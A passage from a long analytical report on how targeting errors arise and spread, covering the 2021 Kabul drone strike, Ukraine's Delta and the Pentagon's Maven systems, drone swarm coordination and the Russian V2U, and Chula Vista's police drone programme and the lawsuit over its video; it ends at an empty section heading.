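Confirmation bias, the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes, also reduces the value of a second report. Suppose an analyst has already heard about the white Corolla. If the driver is a bomber, the analyst will call the loading of the car suspicious 90 per cent of the time, and if he isn't, 60 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90 / 60 = 1.5. Combined with one good report, this raises the odds that he is a bomber to 30 to 99, a probability of 23 per cent.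 An analyst who treats that judgement as an independent report with a ratio of 20 will put the probability at 80 per cent. Said gave the computer bag as an example of this bias. Plenty of people carry computers to work, but anyone who knew how the airport bombing had happened would have found the bag hard to ignore.

McKenzie stressed that the strike was not rushed, because the team had watched the car for eight hours. Watching for longer can make this problem worse. If an innocent driver does 20 observable things in a day, and each has a 10 per cent chance of looking suspicious, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least two will. McKenzie also said that the team had no time to establish a "pattern of life", or a person's normal routine. The two statements are compatible because the team had enough time in eight hours to see several coincidences, but not to learn that this was an ordinary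 working day.

Another source of error is the identity assigned to a track, the record that links successive sightings of one object. In Kabul, somebody mistook a car on the screen for one in the intelligence, so the track was mislabeled from the start. The team then treated accurate observations of Ahmadi's movements as evidence that it was following a bomber. A track can also jump from one car to another when the first goes behind a building, but McKenzie said the team had followed the same Corolla since the morning.

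Information also goes stale at different speeds. A link between a house and an armed group may hold for weeks, but a count of the people in a courtyard is out of date in seconds. Said found that careful study of the footage from two minutes before the launch showed evidence of a child at the compound. But he said in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* that he had weeks to review the data, while the strike cell had hours. The support team that operated the drones could pass extra context to the cell only through a secure chat, which is a poor way to interrupt people about to fire.

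Ground troops can make the same mistake without drones. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong position, wounding two Rangers. If the snipers and gunners had heard the same warning and were looking at the same movement, he had fewer than three independent reports.

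### What Delta and Maven put on the screen

Armies now have software that does much of this combining. Delta, Ukraine's shared battlefield map, has the fuller public description. It started as a single application and grew from the bottom up, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*, whereas the Pentagon has tried to plan its equivalent from the top. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026) that troops add over 8 million objects to the map every month, or about three per second, and that Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day.

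Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* gives an example of how an operator uses Delta. James Andreasen, who wrote it, is a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the mission that supports Ukraine's forces, and he wants the Army to buy Delta. In his example, the operator has 30 live drone feeds open in Vezha, Delta's video component. In the background, an AI platform called Avengers searches the connected feeds, mainly for vehicles and military equipment, and flags a probable vehicle in another crew's video.

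Automation stops there for now. A person looks at the image, classifies the object only as specifically as the evidence allows, perhaps just as "car" or "unknown", and publishes it to the map. Crews, analysts and commanders with permission can then see it, and the commander responsible for the area may attack without asking a distant headquarters.

The record for each object on the map can include its image, coordinates, time, source, earlier sightings and the name or handle of whoever reported it. A user who opens the record can see where the information came from and how old it is. This is an improvement on a chat window, because an analyst who saw a child in a courtyard could attach the sighting to the object, where the person choosing a weapon would find it.

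The record does not establish that reports are independent, because a handle identifies who made a report but not what that person had read beforehand. If a drone crew labels a van as a rocket launcher, and an analyst reads the label, looks at the same blurred image and agrees, the record shows two names for a label that rests on one piece of evidence. Andreasen counts it as a strength that each user inherits the work already done, but users also inherit the mistakes in it. He recommends that units train with stale tracks, duplicate reports, conflicting classifications and decoys.

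Maven Smart System is the closest American counterpart. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label objects in drone video with software. The system now combines large datasets and supports AI-assisted targeting. All US combatant commands use it to analyse intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), and the Pentagon is extending it to logistics, readiness and budgets. NATO has its own version, and AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* reports that it is fully operational.

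In Andreasen's experience, Maven hasn't given local crews the intuitive shared picture that Delta does. A target may appear on a drone crew's screen, go to a staff section as a screenshot, and enter a separate artillery program when someone retypes the coordinates. Each copy can lose the time and origin of the sighting. Public descriptions of Maven give much less detail than those of Delta about whether users can see the source and age of each report behind a symbol.

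### Seventy per cent of what

The best-known performance figure for either system comes from the Ukrainian government. UNITED24 Media's *AI-Powered Battle Network* reports the government's claim that automatic detection finds 70 per cent of unique enemy equipment, in an average of 2.2 seconds. No independent party has publicly confirmed this. If the figure is right, the software misses three items in ten, which may be acceptable for a tool that searches thousands of feeds no person would otherwise watch.

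The figure leaves out false alarms, so a user can't judge from it how far to trust an alert. Suppose that 1 in 100 objects the software examines is enemy equipment, and that the software finds 70 per cent of that equipment. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other objects, only 12 per cent of its alerts are correct, compared with 59 per cent if it wrongly flags 0.5 per cent.

The ministry's strike totals do not show how often Delta's map was wrong, either. Troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in the system in June 2026, but that figure is a count of confirmed hits on enemy targets. For Maven, the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance describes a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon as the testing ground. Exercises can show whether staff find a system useful, but measuring its error rate requires comparing the picture with known answers. No independent evaluation that does this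 and reports numbers is publicly known for the fused picture in either Maven or Delta.

### Fewer errors or faster ones

Ramos believes AI that fused sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. He wants it to inform the decision, not make it. In Kabul there were at least three things for such software to flag, though it could have done more with some than with others.

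The conflicting reports are the easiest problem for software to handle. People under pressure forget a message that doesn't fit, and a program can keep it on the screen beside the car it concerns. The aid office is harder, because software could recognise it only if it was listed in a register of aid groups. McKenzie's wording implies that the team learned only afterwards whose office it was. With such a register, software could have flagged the address at 9:35 in the morning, when the car first stopped there, more than seven hours before the launch. The effect could have been large. If a fact is five times as likely when the driver is innocent as when he is a threat, it lowers an 80 per cent estimate that he is a threat to about 45 per cent.

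The child is the most painful case, and the one where it is least certain that a detector would have helped. Fatigue and a growing belief in a plot don't affect a detector, and even a weak alert might have made someone wait. But the later review of the footage found only a few partly obscured, briefly visible forms, which a model could easily miss. The cell would then have seen a screen showing no people and been falsely reassured once more.

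CEPA's *The Heart of War* makes the opposing argument that in modern war, good software shortens the time between detecting a target and striking it. This is clearly useful on the Ukrainian front, where a vehicle may be under trees before a report has passed through several headquarters. But much of what Avengers looks for there is military equipment, which is easier to identify correctly than a saloon car with jugs in the boot. Success at finding howitzers is therefore weak evidence that such software would identify targets reliably in a city during an evacuation.

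Extra hours did not save Ahmadi. New evidence from separate sources, including his family and the damage to the courtyard, later exposed the mistake. Processing the same video and intercepts faster adds no new evidence, and launching sooner leaves less time to look for it. Software also makes it easier to examine more cars. In the earlier example, 1,000 cars and one echoed report left 40 innocent drivers under suspicion. With 10,000 cars and the same mistake, there would be about 400.

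On this evidence, software would probably reduce errors of attention, such as a forgotten report or an unnoticed figure. But the first and most damaging error in Kabul was an error of inference, in which people linked good intelligence to the wrong house and car. A system that accepted that link and passed it on quickly would spread the error to more people before anyone questioned it. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, says in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that a system must be able to justify what it proposes. A justification that lists two sources helps only if the user can see that one of them came from the other.

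Said's first recommendation was a procedure to counter confirmation bias. One such procedure might be to have someone who knows nothing about the intelligence watch the video before a strike and describe it. In Kabul, that person would have described a man collecting a bag, going to an office, loading some containers and driving home, which would have counted as a second report. Testers could also check the software by entering one sighting three times under different names and measuring whether users become more confident.

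## How drones coordinate in Ukraine when radio links fail

The team that followed Zemari Ahmadi through Kabul could watch live video from as many as six drones for most of a day, but crews in Ukraine can't count on such links because of jamming. To finish a task without a link, a drone needs onboard software to do part of the pilot's job, and a group of drones needs a way to divide the work without instructions from the ground.

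### Jamming and too few pilots

Some drone makers responded to jamming with better radios. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes the Ghost Dragon, a reconnaissance quadcopter whose makers replaced its original control radio with one that scans for clear frequencies and lets the operator switch among six bands. Operators can also control a drone through a fibre-optic cable, which no jammer can block. However, Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, from June 2025, notes that every cable drone still needs its own operator. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash", also expected a cable to reduce the range and payload of Russia's cheap Molniya drone.

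The remaining option is to put more software on the aircraft. CSIS's 2026 study *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes a simple version on the Molniya. The operator picks an object in the video, and if the link fails, the software keeps steering the drone towards it. The software follows contrast and movement, so it can't identify the object.

A shortage of people adds to the pressure. Even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a March 2026 Economist article in The Straits Times. Ukraine has long used drones to make up for a lack of soldiers, as the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* notes. Yurii Fedorenko, a Ukrainian drone commander, says in Euromaidan Press'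 *Ukraine can’t match Russia’s Rubicon drone expansion* that Russia is training thousands of future operators through youth programmes. But in 2025 a Ukrainian brigade near Kharkiv told the Institute for the Study of War that Russian units there still flew mostly radio-controlled drones because they lacked trained operators for cable-controlled ones.

Jamming is a reason to make drones less dependent on their operators, who could also each control more drones to make up for the staff shortage. Neither change requires software that chooses what to attack. A drone that can navigate to an area and avoid nearby drones on its own already saves a pilot a lot of work.

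### Gaza in 2021

In 2021, Israeli military officials told local media that they had used a swarm of small drones in Gaza to locate, identify and attack militants, which is the earliest publicly claimed use of a swarm in combat. The Straits Times reports that the drones were tracking down Hamas groups that fired rockets, and that it is unclear how they communicated with each other.

The Israeli military doesn't appear to have discussed swarming since, and it declined to comment for a September 2025 Wall Street Journal report, which To Vima republished as *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*. Some drone experts took the silence as a sign of technical trouble, though ordinary secrecy would explain it just as well. Without technical evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the drones adjusted to one another or several pilots flew them to the same places.

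Drones can attack in large numbers without coordinating among themselves. In June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 quadcopters from trucks parked near Russian air bases. People coordinated the attack, and remote pilots flew the aircraft. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* uses the attack to show how much damage drones can do without communicating with each other.

### Pasika waits for the operator

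Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, makes Pasika ("apiary"), a system that handles communication, navigation and route planning for small drones. *New Setup Turns Ukrainian Drone Operators Into Squadron Commanders* (Hambling, 2025, in Forbes) describes how a mission works. The operator marks zones on a map and launches the drones together or one after another. Software flies them there and keeps them out of each other's way. The operator can switch between the video feeds, take control of any drone and pick the targets. According to the Straits Times, the drones circle until the operator picks a target.

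A person therefore finds the target, chooses it and approves the attack. Sine's founders told Hambling that Pasika is not an autonomous swarm, which seems accurate. The drones exchange radio messages, but no public account describes them dividing targets among themselves.

Hambling also reports that Pasika can send heavy drones to bomb buildings and firing positions that someone located earlier. Here, unlike in the other uses, a person chooses the target before take-off, and different people may be in the building by the time the drones arrive.

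Sine claims that Pasika makes crews three to five times as efficient as ordinary methods, but declines to share user feedback, citing security. One user, a National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud, told The Straits Times that Pasika had been highly effective against massed assaults that might have moved too fast for individual drones. His account is evidence that the system is useful in combat, but neither he nor the company gives a figure for mistaken targets.

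The public accounts don't explain what circling drones do if the link fails before the operator gives an instruction. Sine Engineering mainly tries to make the link harder to break. Its small radio modules carry encrypted data, and when satellite navigation fails, drones can work out their rough position from the signals of nearby modules. In October 2026, the company also launched a joint initiative with Finland on communications, navigation and onboard autonomy (Culverwell, 2026, *Ukraine's Sine Engineering launches joint defense tech initiative with Finland*).

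### Swarmer's scout and two bombers

Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, leaves more of the coordination to the drones. In July 2024, it planned for each drone to choose its own movements and predict those of the others, according to Mezha Media's *Ukrainian Swarmer is working on an AI system to control UAVs* (2024). The operator would be able to take control only near the target, to confirm the strike.

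In September 2025 a senior Ukrainian officer told the Wall Street Journal that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times. He usually flew three drones, a scout and two bombers, and said that other units had used up to eight. The operator assigns a zone to search for an enemy position. The scout maps a route for the bombers, and the software on the drones determines which of them releases its bombs and when. The mission takes a planner, an operator and a navigator, instead of the nine people otherwise needed.

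The report's most important ambiguity is when the operator authorises the attack. It describes the operator as giving "the command to engage when it is spotted". If the operator gives that command after seeing a trench on the video, a human is in the loop. If the command comes before launch and takes effect when the scout's software recognises a trench, the operator has approved only a kind of target in an area, and the software classifies what it finds there. The Straits Times describes the operator using the scout to find the target and the bombers then engaging automatically, which fits the first reading better.

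Statements from Swarmer leave it unclear whether an operator approves each strike. *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, describing ten drones with orders to find and strike tanks or jamming equipment in an area. He compares this to a "kill box", a military term for a zone that a commander has opened to attack, and says that whoever assigns the task must make sure no civilians are there. Five months later, in *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026), writing as developers of Swarmer's software, described an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision. Both descriptions may be accurate for different missions, and a commander would need to know before take-off which one applied.

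Fink and Westlake also say that the software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The figure comes from a company, and they don't say how many of those missions involved drones dividing tasks among themselves. Kupriienko has said that cooperative autonomy is not yet widespread.

One reason is radio capacity. Kupriienko strictly defines a swarm as a leaderless group in which every drone has full information about all the others. If each drone updates every other drone separately, n drones need n × (n − 1) messages per round. Three drones need 6, eight need 56 and 25 need 600. A swarm of 690, the largest Kupriienko says is possible today, needs 475,410. Broadcasting each update once to the whole group greatly reduces the number of messages, but drones at the edge still need others to relay messages to them. The Ukrainian officer recalled that his drones had at one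 stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded the network. Some Ukrainian analysts in the Straits Times article say mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because of this problem.

### What examiners found in the V2U

Russia has used the V2U, a small winged attack drone, in combat since about February 2025. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate examined captured V2Us and published its findings that June. It reported the drone's "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The captured drones also carried a mobile-phone modem through which an operator could fly them manually.

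The claim that V2Us coordinate comes from Beskrestnov, who has inspected recovered drones. In May 2025 he reported that seven V2Us had formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk before diving at vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market. He said coloured wings helped the drones recognise one another. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) notes that the directorate did not address whether V2Us coordinate.

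If the targets were civilian and the drones selected them, Long War Journal gives two possible explanations. The software may have been unable to distinguish civilian from military targets, or its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets because soldiers on both sides use them. Alternatively, an operator may have chosen some of the targets through the modem. Calibre Defence thought at the time that software could recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers but would have great difficulty identifying a civilian car with soldiers in it.

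CSIS makes the strongest claim, concluding that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". Its main evidence is that V2U drones Ukrainians recovered in June and July 2025 had modems, but those recovered in October and November had no external communication system, so nobody could have approved a target after launch. CSIS is more cautious about whether the coloured wings help the drones coordinate, and calls that interpretation "inferential".

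In February 2026, Beskrestnov reported a Chinese mesh modem on a V2U, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems into V2U Strike Drones*. In a mesh network, each drone relays messages for the others, and Beskrestnov says the Russians use it to control their drones in real time. The version without a modem may have been one of several variants, and whether anyone could intervene depends on which variant was flying.

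CSIS and Long War Journal are outside analysts, but they rely heavily on what Ukrainian specialists found in drone wreckage. Wreckage shows what a drone was able to do, which may differ from what it did. A modem proves that an operator could have intervened, but not that one did. Similarly, a camera with a powerful computer doesn't prove that software picked the target on a particular day. The argument over a UN report on drones in Libya also stems from this difference between what a drone could do and what it did.

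| System | Who finds the target | Who chooses it | Who approves the attack | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika, 2025–26 | The operator, on video or beforehand | The operator | The operator, usually while the drone circles | Company statements and one soldier |
| Swarmer's trio, 2025 | The scout, in a zone that the operator sets; accounts differ on how much the operator does | The operator, or software within the operator's limits | A person, according to the company; whether before or after the sighting is unclear | One officer and company statements |
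| V2U with a modem, mid-2025 | Software or an operator | Software or an operator | Possibly an operator | Ukrainian examination of captured drones |
| V2U without a modem, late 2025 | Software | Software | Nobody after launch | Ukrainian examination, as analysed by CSIS |

### How one drone's mistake moves down the line

The Straits Times article describes how V2Us divide targets among themselves. Each colour has a priority rank, so a red drone might take the most important target and an orange one the next. If the second drone detects that the first has missed, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of its predecessor may act ahead of its turn and cause the drones behind it to do the same. The article gives no source for this information, so this weakness is best treated as reported, not established.

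Suppose seven unarmed drones search seven stretches of river, numbered in order of urgency, and each drone moves up one place if the drone ahead drops out. Low sun blinds drone 3's camera, and it loses sight of drone 2. Its software treats a drone it can't see as gone, so it moves up to stretch 2. Drone 4 sees this and moves up to stretch 3, and drones 5, 6 and 7 follow. Five drones are now in the wrong place, with two searching stretch 2 and none searching stretch 7. Only drone 3 made an error, since the other four saw the drone ahead correctly and followed the rule.

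An example with invented numbers shows how flying in a queue increases the number of drones that end up in the wrong place. Suppose each of the six following drones has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly losing sight of the one in front during a mission. The chance of at least one such error is then 26 per cent. If each error displaced only the drone that made it, an average of 0.3 drones per mission would end up in the wrong place. Because every drone behind the first error is displaced too, the average is 0.97, more than three times as many.

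Removing the rule would be a poor remedy because the rule also lets the group cover for a drone that really has crashed. It would be better for drone 3 to check with the others before it moves, since drone 1 may still be able to see drone 2. However, that check needs a working radio link, and the drones coordinate by sight so that they don't need one.

### Three drones, two search areas

Radio silence doesn't show whether a drone has crashed or is only out of range. Suppose three unarmed drones have to search two areas and divide the work by auction, each bidding the number of minutes it would need to reach an area.

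| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Drone 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Drone 3 | 4 | 5 |

With the lowest bids, drone 1 takes North and drone 2 takes South, and drone 3 stays in reserve.

Drone 1 then flies behind a ridge and loses contact with the others, but it keeps searching North as assigned. Drones 2 and 3 can still communicate with each other. After a minute without a signal from drone 1, their software marks North as unassigned and holds a new auction, which drone 3 wins because drone 2 is busy. Drones 1 and 3 are now both assigned to North, and the software on either side of the split network cannot detect the conflict.

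When drone 1 comes out from behind the ridge, the drones compare their lists and find that drones 1 and 3 have both claimed North. To resolve this without a leader, they need a rule that gives every drone the same answer from the same information. For example, the lower bid could keep the area, with ties going to the lower drone number. Drone 1 bid 2 and drone 3 bid 4, so drone 1 keeps North and drone 3 goes back into reserve. The drones can also combine their records of the ground they have covered, so that none of them flies it a third time.

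Agreement rules can't recover the wasted flying. Suppose North has ten strips, and by the time contact returns, drone 1 has searched strips 1 to 4 and drone 3 has searched strips 1 to 6. Together they have flown ten strips but covered only six. If replacements had been required to start at the far end, drone 3 would have searched strips 10 down to 5, completing the area. Drones can follow this rule without contact if they have agreed on it beforehand.

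Until contact returns, no rule lets drones 2 and 3 determine whether drone 1 is still flying, has found the missing person, or has received a new order from the operator. Waiting longer before reassigning its area reduces the chance of doing so needlessly, but never to zero. Suppose that 1 in 20 silences is caused by a crash and the rest are temporary, and that half of the remaining temporary ones end each minute. A drone silent for one minute then has about a 10 per cent chance of having crashed, rising to 30 per cent after three minutes and 63 per cent after five. If it did crash, no drone searched North during those five minutes.

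Engineers can prevent two drones from being assigned the same area by putting a time limit on each claim. Drone 1 might claim North for five minutes at a time. If it can't renew the claim, it has to leave by the time the claim expires, and the other drones wait until then before taking over. As long as their clocks agree, two drones will never search North at once. However, drone 1 will have to abandon a search that is going well if a ridge blocks the radio link it needs to renew its claim.

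Kupriienko says that when a drone in a swarm fails, the others redistribute its work in real time. They can do this only if they know it has failed. In a search, a wrong guess wastes battery and time, but the drones can correct the plan afterwards. If a lost radio link splits an armed swarm, both halves may assign the same target, or one half may not hear that the commander has called off the attack. The drones cannot undo a strike when they reconnect.

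### Approval before the link fails

A commander who requires fresh approval for every attack accepts that jamming will stop the attacks. If Pasika's drones are circling when the link fails and nobody has picked a target, the safe outcome is for them to begin their lost-link behaviour without attacking. This gives the enemy a strong reason to buy more jammers, but it also prevents a mistaken identification during the blackout from killing anyone.

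If drones are allowed to continue after losing their link, the human decision comes earlier, and how much earlier matters. A Molniya operator has already picked the object on the screen when the link fails, so the software is carrying out a recent choice. Wood and colleagues discuss this "last mile targeting" separately from swarms and from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. A V2U without a modem, by contrast, can fly for up to an hour, and the only human judgement involved is in the limits somebody loaded before launch.

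Kupriienko likens the responsibility of the person who assigns a swarm's task to that of someone who fires Grad rockets or other artillery. The comparison is right that using a machine doesn't excuse the person who sent it. But a rocket lands soon after launch, and a drone may search for much longer. Suppose the area is clear of civilians at launch and that someone enters it on average once every 30 minutes, at random. The chance that nobody has entered after t minutes is

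chance still clear = e^(−t/30)

which is 97 per cent after one minute, 72 per cent after ten and 14 per cent after an hour. A check that was good enough for a rocket is worth little by the end of a long search.

If the limits set before the link fails are the only control, they need to be narrow. A commander can shorten the time, shrink the area, cap the number of attacks and restrict the kinds of target. Software can follow some restrictions much more easily than others, so "armoured vehicles only" is far safer than "enemy vehicles" on a front where soldiers drive civilian cars. Every limit also lets some real targets escape, and none corrects bad initial information, such as an old sighting on a shared map like Delta. Fink and Westlake, who want NATO to adopt this technology, concede that once communications begin to fail there may be little opportunity to correct weak intelligence.

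A commander can also choose which actions the drones may take without a link. They might continue to navigate, keep apart and search, but wait for a person's approval before using a weapon. Approvals could expire, like drone 1's claim to North, so that a drone couldn't act on one from half an hour earlier. This keeps most of automation's benefit against jamming, but the attack still stops until the link returns. The operator may then face requests from every drone at once, when supervision is hardest. Kupriienko says that a person can step in when a single drone goes wrong, but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". If he is right, a commander can't count on a veto during the mission, even with a good link.

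He also says that Swarmer's testing aims to make every error traceable to its cause. That is harder in combat than on a test range, because a drone that explodes destroys its own records and can't transmit them first if it has no link. The audit log may then contain only what people recorded before launch, so it should at least include the area, the time limit, the permitted targets, the intelligence behind them and the name of the person who approved them.

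## Police and border drones in the United States

In 2018 Chula Vista, a Californian city near the Mexican border, became the first US city to send drones to emergency calls before officers arrive, a practice that police call "drone as first responder". Hundreds of American agencies have since adopted it. Chula Vista's police fly their drones in much easier conditions than crews have in Ukraine. Nobody jams the radio links, the drones carry no weapons, and the city publishes maps of their emergency flights.

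The city's records and a long lawsuit over its video give outsiders an unusual chance to check what a drone fleet does. At the border, the US military shot down a drone in February 2026 that turned out to belong to the border agency.

### A fall on a Saturday afternoon

On 27 March 2021 police flew a drone after hearing a call about an elderly man who had fallen and seemed to need help. *Castañares v. Superior Court* (2023), a California Court of Appeal ruling on public access to drone video, quotes the police note on the flight.

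The drone pilot, a police officer at headquarters, heard the call on Live911, software that streams emergency calls to police live. A pilot can launch before a dispatcher has assigned a patrol car, according to *Drone Cops*, Government Technology's analysis of the city's data. Patrol officers can also ask for a drone.

The drone takes off from a rooftop and climbs to 200 or 300 feet. Pilots fly the main aircraft remotely, according to *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*, a 2026 San Diego Union-Tribune article reprinted by UAS Vision. The department also owns a "drone-in-a-box" that launches, navigates and returns to base by itself. In the programme that the court examined, an officer decided which calls should get a drone. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a guide for police forces, presents autonomous deployment as the next step.

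The camera starts recording when the drone sets off, and officers can watch the video on their phones. That Saturday the drone arrived before any police unit, but firefighters were already tending to the man, and the pilot told the officers. The police log contained the time, the place and a few lines about the call. The department may delete the video after 30 days or keep it for up to three years, depending on how it classifies the incident. Since April 2021 the department has also published each flight path online with a short reason for the flight.

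Nine days after the fall, Arturo Castañares, a journalist who publishes La Prensa San Diego, asked for the video of every drone flight that month. The dispute over how much of the footage he could get lasted more than four years.

### An average without the slow flights

The Chula Vista Police Department (2026) reports that its drones had flown more than 25,000 missions by 8 May 2026. They reached the scene first on 17,170 missions (about 69 per cent) and contributed to 4,138 arrests. On 4,629 missions (about 18.5 per cent), patrol officers didn't need to go.

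The department also reports an average response time of 96.98 seconds, but only for flights in which the drone arrived before patrol officers. Leaving out the slower flights lowers the average. Suppose a drone reaches seven nearby calls in 1.5 minutes each and three distant calls in 8 minutes each, and patrol cars reach the distant calls first. The drone's average would be 1.5 minutes for the calls where it arrived first, but about 3.5 minutes for all ten.

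Police drones reach calls faster than patrol officers in two published comparisons. Government Technology found that in 2024 drones took an average of about 3.5 minutes to reach the most urgent calls, while patrol units took nearly 8 minutes. Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) puts response times for 911 calls at four to five minutes for drones and six to nine for officers.

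The programme reached 10,000 missions in March 2022, 20,000 in July 2024 and 25,000 in May 2026. It averaged about 360 missions a month between the first two dates and 230 a month between the last two. Sergeant Anthony Molina told Government Technology that privacy concerns had led the department to begin limiting which calls it flies to, which may explain part of the decline.

The department reports 46 drones under a state law on military-grade police equipment, but only about seven are purpose-built for emergency calls. Officers can check out about ten more for field use, and the rest are old machines that no longer fly. Two full-time pilots cover the whole city.

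### What the extra minutes achieve

The drone's early arrival made no difference to the man who fell, because a fire crew was already with him. The city would presumably still count that flight as first on scene, because it compares drones with patrol officers. In October 2023 a drone probably helped save a life. Callers had given the wrong location for a burning car beside a freeway, and the drone's pilot found the car and guided officers to it moments before flames engulfed it.

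In the department's best-known case, from 2019, witnesses reported a man waving a gun, but a drone pilot saw him light a cigarette with it. Knowing that it was a lighter must have made the officers' approach safer, but nobody can say how the encounter would have gone without the drone. The case also doesn't show how often pilots mistake a real gun for a toy.

The best evidence on speed comes from a trial in Montgomery County, Maryland, run by Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist who spent 20 years as a police officer. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* calls it the world's first randomised trial of such drones. The trial covered 652 deployments between December 2025 and April 2026. Drones arrived in a median of 4.6 minutes, compared with 12.3 for patrols. Pilots closed 19.5 per cent of the calls without sending an officer, very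 close to Chula Vista's figure. Response times also improved on calls that got no drone, which is consistent with drones freeing patrol cars for other work.

The trial is good evidence that drones save police time, although the university's summary doesn't explain how the researchers assigned calls. The trial doesn't show whether drones reduce the use of force or are worth their cost. Closing a call from the air also isn't always a good result. If Chula Vista's pilots misjudged 2 per cent of the calls they closed, about 90 people who needed an officer didn't get one. A simple check would be to count how many closed calls were followed by another call from the same address.

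Evidence that drones help to solve crimes is much weaker. CLJC, a group that urged Berkeley, California, not to buy police drones, compared crime categories in San Francisco. The share of cases police cleared rose by 10 percentage points in categories with heavy drone use and by 67.3 points in a control group. A 67-point rise is so large that something other than drones, perhaps how police recorded cases, probably changed too. CLJC cautions that its comparison is descriptive and can't show cause. Coles (2026) has registered a better-designed San Francisco study in *Trial Phoenix*, which compares calls in a district with drones and a district without them.

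RAND (2021) evaluated an older aerial programme that flew surveillance planes over Baltimore and produced evidence on only 10 per cent of the crimes it targeted. Among cases that police hadn't solved within a day, those with aerial evidence had a clearance rate 7 percentage points higher than similar cases without it. Even if the planes caused that whole difference, they raised the clearance rate across all targeted crimes by at most 0.7 of a percentage point. Drones sent to specific calls may do better, but they need to be tested separately.

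Chula Vista spends $1.5 million a year on maintenance and personnel for its drones, or roughly $550 per mission at the recent pace of about 2,700 missions a year. If saving patrol trips were the only benefit, each trip saved would cost about $3,000. The department would reply that the main benefit is safer encounters, but that benefit has the least supporting data. Alex Hernandez, the police chief of neighbouring National City, told the Union-Tribune that he probably wouldn't expand his own fleet because of the price.

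### Flights that match no call

WIRED analysed about 10,000 Chula Vista drone flights from July 2021 to September 2023. It couldn't tie about one in ten to a specific call for service, according to a summary in Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024).

The department says it doesn't use drones for patrol or general surveillance, and a flight with no matching call doesn't prove otherwise. The pilot may have entered the wrong incident number or supported an investigation that began without a call. However, a resident who looks up such a flight can't tell whether the pilot made a clerical error or watched a private gathering out of curiosity. Vague labels also confuse residents. Molina explained that "unknown problem" could mean that a caller had only screamed and police had to go at once, but residents took it to mean something trivial. The department has since begun to change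 its wording.

WIRED also found that the flight paths exposed poorer residents to the cameras far more often than wealthier ones. Part of the reason may be where people call from. In 2019 the department placed its second launch site so that drones covered a third of the city's area but nearly 70 per cent of its priority calls. Suppose one district makes 300 calls and another makes 100, and police send a drone to the same share of each. Both districts get equal service per call, but the busier one gets three times as many flights. The police can then truthfully say that they follow the calls, even though they film residents of the busier district more, including those who never called.

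### Five hundred and thirty-seven videos

The city refused Castañares's request, arguing that all drone video was investigative. A trial judge agreed in April 2023, but the appeal court overturned that ruling in December. It held that video in an investigation file is exempt from disclosure, as is video from a flight to find out whether someone was breaking the law, even if police never opened a file. Video of other calls, such as a water leak or a mountain lion in the street, doesn't qualify for that exemption, though the city could still argue that privacy or the cost of editing outweighed the public's interest.

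The time needed to redact the footage was a serious argument against releasing it. The request covered 537 video files totaling almost 92 hours. A police manager estimated that each hour of video would take 20 hours to redact, or 229 working days in all. The court suggested that the city could use written logs to sort the flights without watching the footage.

La Prensa San Diego's *LPSD Publisher Wins Lawsuit Over Police Drone Videos* (2025), an account from the winning side, reports that the city sorted 356 videos into 298 with a case number, 51 about possible offences without one, and seven about other calls. The city still tried to withhold them all, including one of a flight to check on road debris that somebody had already cleared. In May 2025 the judge watched 37 disputed videos and ordered the city to release 25, some with faces and addresses blurred. If those 25 were of average length,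 redacting them would take about 16 working days.

Chula Vista's city council voted that July to take the case to the California Supreme Court, which had already declined it once. The city argued that the ruling conflicted with laws protecting private information in police records. StateScoop reported that the court declined again, which left the lower courts' rulings in place.

The principle that police in California can't treat every drone recording as secret matters more than the 25 videos. But Castañares didn't challenge the withholding of the 298 videos with case numbers, 84 per cent of the total. The public can therefore see video of a flight to an empty stretch of road, but generally not of one that ended in an arrest, where a pilot's mistake could do much more harm.

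### What a second database adds

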